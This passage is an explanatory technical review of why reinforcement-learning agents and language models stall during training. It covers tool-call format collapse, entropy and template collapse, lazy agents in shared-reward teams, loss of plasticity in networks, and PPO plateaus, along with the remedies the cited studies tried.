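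The tool bonus led to about three times as many crops per question, but the crops overlapped as much as before, so it didn't broaden the agent's search either. The agent with the entropy bonus looked at a wider range of places.

Training on final answers can also increase tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model learning to solve arithmetic puzzles went from less than one working tool call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy improved. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls to 6.8, more than its problems needed, because a reward for correctness doesn't penalize extra calls. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for accuracy often skipped its image tools and guessed. The simple gradient above allows for all of these results, because its sign depends on whether calling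 a tool currently helps. Outcome-based training has no general tendency to make agents idle.

### When the format of a call breaks down

Training can also damage the format of an agent's tool calls, which stops it from acting. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on tasks that required several tools in sequence. The performance of one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, dropped abruptly to almost nothing.

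A tool call begins with a special marker, and another marker ends the agent's turn. During training, fragments of these markers began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually, the model typically output only the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the turn, so it took no action.

Hao and colleagues argue that the models kept the underlying ability to use tools, because performance was relatively stable when they tested models trained this way with a different prompt format. They attribute the collapse to training that made the markers too likely to appear in the wrong combinations.

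Training on examples of correct tool use before reinforcement learning kept Qwen2.5-1.5B stable. Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed occasionally, but it performed much better before collapsing. Alternating reinforcement learning with training on correct solutions improved stability further. A correct solution gives the model exact text to learn from, even when all its own attempts fail. However, alternating the two methods worsened performance on unfamiliar formats and content.

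### Why variety disappears

An agent may use its tools correctly and still stop improving because it makes nearly the same attempt every time. This is entropy collapse: the policy becomes almost deterministic and no longer samples alternatives it could learn from. For a single choice, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

If training changes the number $z_a$ behind each action's softmax probability by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, entropy changes by approximately

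$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when training raises the probability of actions that are already likely, and can rise when it raises the probability of unlikely ones. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its entropy is 0.33. If the common answer is right, entropy falls to 0.06 as training pushes that answer's probability to 99%. If the rare answer is right, entropy first rises to 0.69, when the two answers are equally likely, and then falls. A capable model's usual answers tend to be its best ones, so entropy mostly falls.

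Some of this decline is what successful learning looks like. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance and entropy were closely related in training without measures to preserve entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is performance, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the model and task. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of $b - a$ when entropy is zero. If entropy starts at 1, the model has made 94% of the possible gain by the time entropy falls to 0.1. The formula is an empirical fit, so it may not hold if the training changes.

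Low entropy also removes the differences that GRPO learns from. If a model gives its favourite answer with probability 0.9, all eight answers in a group are the same 43% of the time. This rises to 92% at a probability of 0.99 and 99% at 0.999. Identical answers normally earn identical rewards, so all their advantages are zero. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, identify prompts that provide no learning signal as one of the two main sources of wasted computation in this kind of training.

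Long tasks magnify small losses of variety. An agent that takes its usual action 90% of the time on each of 75 turns almost never follows its usual path for the whole task. At 99%, it follows that path in 47% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in 93%. These figures assume that turns are independent, which real turns aren't, but an early choice about what to search for limits what the agent can find later.

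### Why more of the same training makes it worse

In the simplest case, further training on identical attempts does nothing, but in practice further training can make the problem worse. The groups of attempts that still vary mostly contain the usual approach and an occasional departure. Early departures tend to be clumsy and fail, and each failure strengthens the usual approach and makes later departures rarer.

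As real differences between attempts disappear, more of the GRPO update follows noise in the grading. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent and used another language model to grade its answers on a continuous scale. Two attempts that score 0.80 and 0.30 differ substantially, but a difference of 0.02 may only reflect the grader's inconsistency. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so in a group of two it gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. Tang and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division, so the advantages are ±0.50 in the first case and ±0.02 in the second.

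A trainer can discard groups whose rewards are all identical and sample new ones, but if 95% of groups are like this, it has to sample an average of 20 to get one useful group. Kim and colleagues stopped a training run when a single update needed more than ten rounds of resampling.

A collapsed policy lacks varied experience, but its network needn't have lost plasticity. The remedies here therefore aim to restore or preserve variety.

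### Preserving variety

The obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, but its strength is hard to choose. Kim and colleagues found that a small fixed bonus had little effect, while a larger one could make the model mix languages or repeat itself in loops. They settled on one that adjusts itself, with weight

$$\lambda = 0.03\,\max(0.9 - H,\,0)$$

It is zero while entropy is at least 0.9 and grows as entropy falls below that.

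Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance above. Their Clip-Cov method excludes some of these tokens from the update, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the tokens' probabilities. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent trained on a small budget. Entropy collapsed in the first and exploded in the next two. The fourth loosened the limit on how much the probability of unlikely tokens can rise, but this was not enough by itself. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy rose and fell by decreasing amounts.

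Tang and colleagues intervene only after a collapse. Their agent answers research questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 tool turns per attempt. They monitor entropy and the average score of the answers, and declare a collapse when entropy has dropped sharply while the score has stayed level for several checks in a row. They don't count falling entropy as a collapse if the score is rising, because the agent may be settling on a good strategy.

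When their agent collapsed, they restored the network and the optimiser's state from a checkpoint saved at step 20. They then strengthened the entropy bonus, lowered the learning rate by a quarter, and continued training. Entropy recovered, and at step 25 the agent scored 42.3% on a validation set of browsing questions, higher than the original continuation. Continuing without changes had brought no improvement, and collecting attempts alone took about 25 minutes per step.

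This is one rescue of one agent, and it changed both the bonus and the learning rate, so their effects can't be separated. The score also depends heavily on the turn limit. The agent got 35.7% with a limit of 50 turns instead of 75, so a fair comparison of the two continuations needs the same limit for both.

In this project, tool use grew from 14 calls per attempt in the first five steps to 22 in the last five, although wrong attempts contained more calls than right ones throughout. The training recipe may have helped. It gave every attempt equal weight regardless of length, raised the limit on tool turns from 25 to 75 in stages, and subtracted 0.1 points from failed attempts with fewer than three calls. The penalty didn't apply to right answers found quickly, so it didn't encourage pointless searching as a reward for each call can.

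### Repetition that entropy doesn't detect

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on simple games that take several turns. They describe an "echo trap", in which the agent's reasoning becomes repetitive and its attempts become more alike. The spread of rewards within a group of attempts often fell before performance did, so a fall in spread is a useful early warning. Training mainly on the starting situations with the greatest spread delayed the collapse.

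Its successor, *RAGEN-2* (2026), describes a failure that can occur while entropy looks healthy. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the model's reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

The first, the entropy for a given prompt, measures how much the reasoning varies when the model sees that prompt repeatedly. Trainers usually monitor this quantity. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. A model that picks one of eight stock passages at random, whatever the prompt, has an entropy of 2.08 but zero mutual information. The paper calls this template collapse.

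It attributes the problem to groups of attempts that earn similar rewards. The task signal is then weak, so the entropy bonus and KL anchor, which apply to every prompt, dominate the update. An entropy bonus may therefore preserve the wrong kind of variety. It again proposes training on prompts whose attempts earn clearly different rewards.

### Lazy agents in teams

When several agents share one reward, an agent can earn it while contributing nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues called this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). One agent learns something useful first, and the other learns to stay out of the way because its exploration disrupts the first agent and lowers the team's reward.

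Suppose one agent alone completes a task 80% of the time. A beginner that tries to help gets in the way and lowers this to 70%, so training pushes the beginner towards inaction. This inaction is suboptimal because a skilled helper would raise the success rate to 95%, but once the beginner stops trying, it no longer gets the practice that would make it useful.

Shared credit adds a separate difficulty. If the helper's action makes no difference in a particular attempt, the action still gets a positive advantage when the team succeeds and a negative one when it fails. These cancel out on average, but they add noise that can hide the effect of actions that do matter. Sunehag and colleagues had the network estimate the team's value as a sum of one value per agent:

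$$Q_{\text{team}} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_n$$

Each agent then chooses actions using its own term. Another approach scores an agent by the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent's contribution. Assigning credit more accurately can't remove the first difficulty. In the example, the beginner's true contribution is −10 points, so it needs protected practice or some training on its own before it joins the team.

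*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found lazy behavior in a pair of language-model agents. One agent plans and monitors the work while the other carries out the reasoning, and both learn from whether the final answer is right. During training, one of them came to do nearly all the work.

The paper traces part of this to the training objective, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt succeed with the same advantage, each turn gets half of the update in the first and a sixth in the second. Training therefore reinforces each turn of the shorter attempt three times as strongly, which favours agents that hand over little and finish quickly. The paper proposes estimating how much each turn influences what follows and rewarding turns that have an effect. It also proposes letting the reasoning agent discard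 earlier text and start again, because longer conversations contain more mistakes that can mislead it.

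## Agents that lose the ability to learn

An agent can stop improving even while it collects useful experience, because its network has become worse at learning from that experience. This loss of plasticity can begin after the agent has done well for millions of steps, and more of the same training usually makes the loss worse.

### Telling it apart from forgetting and poor exploration

Klein and colleagues define lost plasticity by comparing the old network with a fresh one on the same new data. Some studies, such as *AltNet* (2025), measure the agent's performance instead, so other problems can look like lost plasticity.

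Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game, trains on another game for a while, and scores 20 when it returns to the first. It has forgotten much of the first game, but if it gets back to 100 as fast as a new agent would, it has lost no plasticity. If it levels off at 60 where a new agent would reach 100, it has either lost plasticity or stopped exploring.

To rule out poor exploration as the reason an agent has stopped learning, researchers can train a copy of its network on a fixed set of examples, so the agent's choices no longer affect the training data. The targets are often the outputs of a randomly initialised network, because earlier learning helps little in predicting them.

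### A simulated ant that could no longer walk

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. The networks got up to 88% right on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, the networks did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

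Dohare and colleagues then used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to move forward. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

In the next experiment, the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. The agent improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Similar experiments usually last only about 3 million steps, so most would have ended before the decline. Even with constant friction, the agent's training data kept changing, because each new version of the policy led it into different situations.

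Dohare and colleagues attribute this collapse to both forgetting and lost plasticity. The agent forgot a good way of walking and then failed to relearn one in the remaining steps, which shows that it had also lost plasticity.

The decline came from how training updated the weights, not from the reward. The reward included 1 point for every step of an episode, so an ant standing still for all 1,000 steps would have earned about 1,000 points, and walking forward earned more.

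Part of the problem was Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. It keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

With a steady gradient, each weight moves by the learning rate $\eta$ per update. The default settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $v$ reacts much more slowly than $m$. If tiny gradients suddenly become large and stay large, the weight moves by about $3.2\eta$ on the first update and $6.6\eta$ on the twelfth. When both settings are 0.99, no update exceeds $\eta$ in this example. Dohare and colleagues found that setting both to 0.99 made the ant's failure less severe, but the agent still got much worse over successive changes in friction.

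### Dormant units, growing weights and lost diversity

As the ant's performance fell, most units in its network became dormant. Most units are ReLUs, which output zero for all negative inputs. If training makes a unit's input negative in every situation the agent meets, further training can't change that unit's incoming weights.

Many studies use a broader measure, which Klein and colleagues describe in their survey. It divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer:

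$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,|h_k|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $N$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit counts as dormant if $s_i$ is below a small threshold. This measure misses units stuck at a high output. For example, a tanh unit only outputs values between −1 and 1. When its inputs add up to 5, its output is 0.9999, and small changes to the inputs barely change it.

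The weights of the ant's network also grew steadily. Large weights often make the error very sensitive to some weight changes and insensitive to others. If the curvature of the error is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.02. At that rate, the remaining error in the flatter direction shrinks by only 2% per update.

Finally, the units became more alike. One way to measure their diversity is the effective rank, which uses the singular values of a layer's outputs, a measure of how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction. If $p_k$ is each singular value's share of the total,

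$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network with such a low effective rank represents different situations in nearly the same way, which makes it hard to learn different actions for them.

These changes accompany lost plasticity, but they don't fully explain it. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Dohare and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The network lost more plasticity than with ordinary training, although all three measures were about the same in both cases.

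### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units with new ones during training. After each ordinary gradient update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. Update each unit's utility, a running average of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights: $u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$.
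2. Count the units that have existed for more than a set number of updates, multiply the count by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, choose the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough.
4. Give this unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.
5. Set its utility and age to zero and subtract 1 from the total.

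The new unit doesn't initially affect the agent's behaviour because its outgoing weights are zero. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would soon replace it. For the ant, the replacement rate was 0.0001 and the age limit was 10,000 updates. At that rate, in a layer of 256 units that are all past the age limit, the algorithm replaces one about every 39 updates.

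When friction was constant, PPO with continual backpropagation kept improving for all 50 million steps and had few dormant units. This version also used mild L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero at each update, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings.

L2 regularisation alone prevented much of the decline only when it was ten times as strong, and the agent then got stuck with a worse policy. On a simulated two-legged walker, some decline remained even at that strength. The combination prevented the decline on the ant, the walker and a one-legged hopper.

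All these agents had the same reward as the one that collapsed, so the way training updated the network must have caused the difference. Dohare and colleagues conclude that long-term learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their image experiments don't fully support this, because L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, kept a network learning well for at least 5,000 tasks.

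### Why PPO's limit on policy changes fails

An agent's performance can collapse suddenly during PPO training, even though PPO limits how far the policy moves in each round. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *No Representation, No Trust*. They trained agents with PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. Making more passes over each batch of experience made the collapse happen earlier.

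The limit applies separately to each situation in the training data. This works as long as an update for one situation has little effect on the others. When a network has lost its diversity, an update for one situation also changes its behaviour in many others.

For example, suppose a collapsed network represents situation X by the number 1 and situation Y by the number 2, and the log-odds of an action are $\theta$ times that number. At $\theta = 0$ the action has a probability of 0.5 in both situations. If the action did well in both, PPO raises its probability. With a limit of a fifth, PPO stops using the data from a situation once the probability there has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. In Y this happens at $\theta = 0.20$, but the data from X keep raising $\theta$ until it reaches 0.41. By then the probability in Y is 0.69, an increase of 38%.

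Moalla and colleagues found the largest violations of the limit on policy changes around the time the representation collapsed. The collapse makes the violations worse, and the large policy changes damage the representation further.

In a fully collapsed network, all the units in the last hidden layer are dead, so the output depends only on constants. The agent chooses almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. Entropy stays high, the opposite of entropy collapse, so someone who monitors only entropy would see nothing wrong. Although the agent still tries many actions, it can't learn from them. The improvement from each batch shrank, and the network became much worse at fitting arbitrary targets.

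To test this explanation, Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the representation itself. If $\phi(s)$ is the input to the last hidden layer's units in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\|\phi_{\text{new}}(s) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s)\|^2$$

The penalty preserved more diversity and reduced violations of PPO's limit. It also eliminated the collapse in the games Phoenix and NameThisGame. Clearing Adam's running averages before each round sometimes helped but didn't reliably prevent collapse.

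The frequency of rewards also mattered. In Phoenix, where rewards are frequent, sharing most of the network between the policy and the critic helped. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the policy collapse. Sharing also did harm in Phoenix when the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards. An agent that rarely earns a reward can therefore have both too little to learn from and a network that is getting worse at learning.

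### Returning to Atari games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Rainbow, an agent highly tuned for individual Atari games. It played five games in rotation, for 20 million frames each, and kept its weights when it switched. In most games, it learned more slowly and ended with a lower score each time it returned. In some, it eventually stopped improving.

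The changes inside the network fit the dormant-unit explanation. While the agent played Alien, its prediction error stayed large, but its gradients became smaller each time it returned to the game. Fewer units were active, and the weights changed less. Abbas and colleagues improved the results by replacing each ReLU with a pair, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$, so that one of the two is active unless $x$ is exactly zero.

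Learning the other games may also have disrupted what the agent had learned, so lost plasticity may not account for the whole decline. When the agent rotated through different versions of the same game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout but not in Freeway or Space Invaders. When it returned to a version of Freeway it had already played, it recovered faster and exceeded its earlier scores. Each setting had only five runs because these experiments took more than a month.

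### Remedies that work in one setting and fail in another

Many remedies come from research on agents that store and reuse a large amount of past experience, as Rainbow does. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tried them on PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. Their agent collected jewels in small mazes, with 100 in each round of training. Between rounds, the researchers shuffled the image's pixels, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old ones.

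An agent that kept its weights did worse than one that started from scratch each round, whether the pixels were shuffled or the mazes were replaced. This is surprising for the mazes, because the new ones came from the same distribution as the old ones, so earlier practice should have helped.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Reduced the problem under all three changes |
| Pulling weights towards their initial values | Reduced the problem under all three changes |
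| Shrinking all weights and adding noise | Reduced the problem under all three changes |
| Reinitialising dormant units | Helped somewhat, but did worse than no remedy when mazes were added |
| Layer normalisation | Solved the problem on the training mazes, with inconsistent results on unseen ones |
| Paired ReLUs | Helped with replaced or added mazes, but not shuffled pixels |
| Resetting the final layer | Failed under all three changes |
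| Plasticity injection | Worse than no remedy under all three changes |

Plasticity injection doubled an agent's score in Phoenix by adding new trainable weights. Juliani and Ash suggest that weight growth is a more basic problem than dead units, since the size of the weights accounted for the apparent effect of dead units on training performance. The remedies that directly limit weight growth did best. Juliani and Ash's evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't establish the cause.

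Klein and colleagues surveyed about 50 remedies and concluded that general regularisation methods, such as layer normalisation, often work better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity. They found little agreement on why the successful methods work. For example, one theory is that a sharply curved error surface causes the loss of plasticity. An optimiser designed to find flatter regions reduced the curvature, but resetting parts of the network led to more reward despite leaving the curvature higher.

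An agent's progress may contribute to its loss of the ability to learn. As the agent earns higher returns, its critic has to predict larger numbers. A prediction that is 10% too low is off by 1 when the return is 10 and by 100 when the return is 1,000. With the usual squared-error loss, the gradient at the network's output is proportional to the error, so it is 100 times as large in the second case. Large gradients make the weights grow.

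More recent research hasn't settled the cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causal mechanisms. Its remedy addresses one of them, weakening gradients, by changing how much each training sample counts. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write that the causes are still not clearly identified. They found that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses, so exploration and plasticity aren't entirely separate.

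Some declines that look like lost plasticity have another main cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, especially when the agent's observations were noisy. But in the most difficult settings, the main problem was instability in the critic, which learns partly from its own predictions. Combining two remedies, resets and layer normalisation, worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

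### Small losses in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models trained by text prediction instead of reinforcement learning. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with new English text.

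At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which wasn't in the main training data. They measured the copy's average prediction error during this training, then discarded the copy. If this average rises from one cycle to the next, the model is getting worse at learning Vietnamese.

Practice with other languages helped most of the models at first, but all of them eventually got worse. The table shows when the decline began, based on additional tests within the cycles.

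| Parameters | Language blocks before decline | Tokens before decline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to these results, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of language blocks before the decline:

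$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The fit is rough. For the model with 53 million parameters, the formula gives 32 blocks instead of 54.

The decline also occurred without abrupt changes of language. The researchers trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the model with 27 million parameters did worse than it had at its first test. When the languages alternated, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

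The measured effects are small, at most a few per cent. The initial improvement was 0.5% for the model with 53 million parameters and just over 1.5% for the largest. In the three smallest models, the error on Vietnamese was 1–2% higher after a block of Japanese than after a block of English, and such differences often hid the loss of plasticity. Unlike an ant that can't relearn to walk, a model that loses this little plasticity can still learn Vietnamese, only slightly less efficiently.

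Nobody has tested whether the power law holds for frontier models, which are far larger. Extended to a billion parameters, it predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits an earlier study, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. But that study measured something different, and one approximate match is weak support for extending the power law further.

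The usual warning signs, dormant units and growing weights, were also unreliable. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and it kept getting worse after its share of dormant units had stopped rising. The 106-million-parameter model's weights shrank for a while as its learning deteriorated.

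### Too much imitation before reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether too much fine-tuning makes the model harder to improve with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model for 2 passes through a set of maths examples and another copy for 32 passes, then trained both with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

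They also tried to repair the model trained for 32 passes by averaging its weights with the original model's, then restoring the original weights of the units that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. The table shows average scores on maths and other reasoning benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.9 points |
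| 32 passes | 10.0% | 14.9% | 4.9 points |
| 32 passes, then repair | 5.4% | 17.5% | 12.1 points |

The longer fine-tuning gave a slightly better model at first but a worse one in the end. The repair made the final model about as good as the one with 2 passes. The gain of 12.1 points overstates the repair's benefit, because the repair had first lowered the score to 5.4%. Averaging the weights alone, without restoring individual units, raised the score to 17.0%.

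Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to lost plasticity. During reinforcement learning, the weights of the model trained for 32 passes changed less, even though its gradients were larger. But its answers were also less varied from the start, with an average entropy of 0.024 per token, compared with 0.184 for the other model. It may have improved less because it had fewer different attempts to learn from, as in entropy collapse. The repair also restored some of that variety, so its success doesn't show which problem mattered more. Training both models on the same fixed set of attempts would help to separate the two.

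The results for tool-using agents were mixed. After reinforcement learning on simulated customer service for a shop, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned for longer completed 70.3% of the shop's tasks, compared with 78.3% for one with moderate fine-tuning. On similar tasks for an airline, the model with longer fine-tuning did better, completing 19.9% compared with 16.1%. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since 32 passes without weight decay is far more than the method needs.

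### Can good settings prevent it?

These failures could be a problem of poor settings with simple remedies. The ant that failed completely used Adam's default settings, and the networks of Moalla and colleagues had neither normalisation nor weight decay. Klein and colleagues found that general regularisation often works best, which suggests that many well-tuned systems may already be adequately protected. Dohare and colleagues themselves expect little benefit from continual backpropagation when developers fine-tune a trained network on only a few tasks.

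But better settings didn't always solve the problem. The ant's performance still declined with better Adam settings, and L2 regularisation strong enough to stop the decline kept the ant from finding better policies. The language models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still lost some plasticity despite weight decay, normalisation and carefully chosen learning rates.

None of these studies measured how often well-tuned systems lose plasticity in practice. The claim that they rarely do is most plausible for training runs of the usual length, because people tune their settings for those runs. The ant's collapse began after about 3 million steps, so someone who tuned PPO on standard runs of that length could easily have missed it.

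## Plateaus, and which kinds of further training end them

People who expect more optimisation to fix a stalled agent may mean running the same training for longer, changing the training procedure, or training many agents and keeping the best.

Running longer helps when the updates still favour better behaviour but are small or rare. With longer training, one of the models that had learned to decline every question began answering again after thousands of steps. Running longer can't help when the updates are zero or only change the policy at random. Changing the step size, the batch size or the exploration bonus, or resetting part of the system, can end a plateau if the change addresses its cause. Selecting among runs or saved checkpoints corrects for bad luck, but it can't produce behaviour that hasn't appeared in any run. If doing nothing earns the most reward, only changing the reward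 helps.

### How far the same training can go

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured what longer training achieves for language models in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They fitted this curve to the share of held-out maths problems that a model solves after an amount of computation $C$:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It achieves half of the possible gain after $C_{\text{mid}}$ of computation, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, the model achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times, and 99% at ten times, after which training longer adds almost nothing.

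Changing the training procedure can change the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02 estimated from three repeated runs. Many other popular changes, such as different ways of normalising advantages, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

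The curve predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half. But Khatri and colleagues fitted it to stable training that was already making progress. A curve with a single rise can't predict that a model will recover after thousands of flat steps.

### Large updates without progress

Beukman and colleagues, who trained the stalled robots, explain how a policy can keep changing without improving. In each round of their main experiments, they ran 2,048 copies of the simulation for 256 steps each, and PPO then made 256 gradient updates on the resulting 524,288 steps.

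They treat each such round as one step of a noisy optimisation. The outer step size is how far the policy moves in a round. The noise is the difference between what looks better on that round's sample and what is really better. If the step is too large for the noise, the policy jumps around a good solution and never settles.

They compare this to a simple problem, finding the minimum of $\|x\|^2$ in 50 dimensions when every gradient contains random noise. Each update with step size $\eta$ is

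$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,(2x + \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the noise, with a total variance of 9. The average squared distance from the minimum eventually settles at

$$\frac{9\,\eta}{4(1-\eta)}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the typical distance is 0.5. Each update still moves $x$ by about 0.32, but a million more updates would bring it no closer. With $\eta = 0.01$, the distance falls to 0.15, although reaching it takes about ten times as many updates. Averaging ten noisy gradients before each update while keeping $\eta = 0.1$ reduces the distance nearly as much, to 0.16.

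The stalled PPO agents behaved similarly, with large gradients and policy changes but a flat success rate. An agent stuck at a poor but stable policy would have shown small changes.

### Testing the cause from a checkpoint

PPO normally limits how far the policy moves from the version that collected the data. Beukman and colleagues varied this limit without changing the data collection by using a variant of PPO that compares the policy with a moving average of its past weights. The older the weights in the average, the more it restrains the policy. When they were only eight updates old on average, the moving average followed the policy too closely to restrain it much, and learning stalled early.

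The age of this average was the setting that got the stalled robots learning again. Training from a stalled agent's checkpoint made progress once the average was older, and switching a successful agent to a younger average brought the plateau back. Lost plasticity and poor exploration therefore can't be the main causes of these plateaus.

Tuning the learning rate of the individual gradient updates didn't make up for the weak restraint. Making more passes over each batch caused earlier plateaus, especially when the restraint was weak, while larger batches allowed bigger policy changes without a plateau. PPO also stops pushing an action's probability only after it has passed the standard limit, so a single large update can overshoot.

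The researchers combine these factors in one ratio, the amount of experience per unit of KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Agents with a low ratio stalled early, while those with a high ratio learned slowly. The best ratio rose with the length of training, so settings that perform best in a short trial can therefore make a long run stall.

### A million simulations and a trillion steps

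Running more copies of the simulation provides more experience per round. It also tightens PPO's limit on how far the policy can change, because the policy that collected the data stays in use for more updates. Beukman and colleagues tried this on Kinetix, a simulation that generates a wide variety of two-dimensional physics tasks. With the default 2,048 copies, agents stopped improving before 10 billion steps and then got worse. With 1,048,576 copies on 128 GPUs, they kept improving up to a trillion steps.

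Each round in the larger run contained about 268 million steps, so a trillion steps took about 3,700 rounds. The default agent needed about 19,000 rounds to reach 10 billion steps. The larger run succeeded with fewer policy changes, each based on much more data.

Kinetix has three levels of complexity, based on how many objects a task can contain, and the researchers ran each setting three times. More copies helped most on the most complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, 65,536 copies seemed to be enough.

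How PPO uses the extra experience also matters. The researchers recommend making more updates while keeping minibatches, the portions of data used for single gradient updates, the same size. When they kept the default 32 minibatches with a million copies, making each 512 times as large, performance was much worse. For speed, their main run used a compromise of 1,024 minibatches, each 16 times the default size, with four times the learning rate. On simulated robot hands, cutting the minibatch size from 98,304 to 16,384 substantially improved both ordinary PPO and a competing method designed for many parallel simulations.

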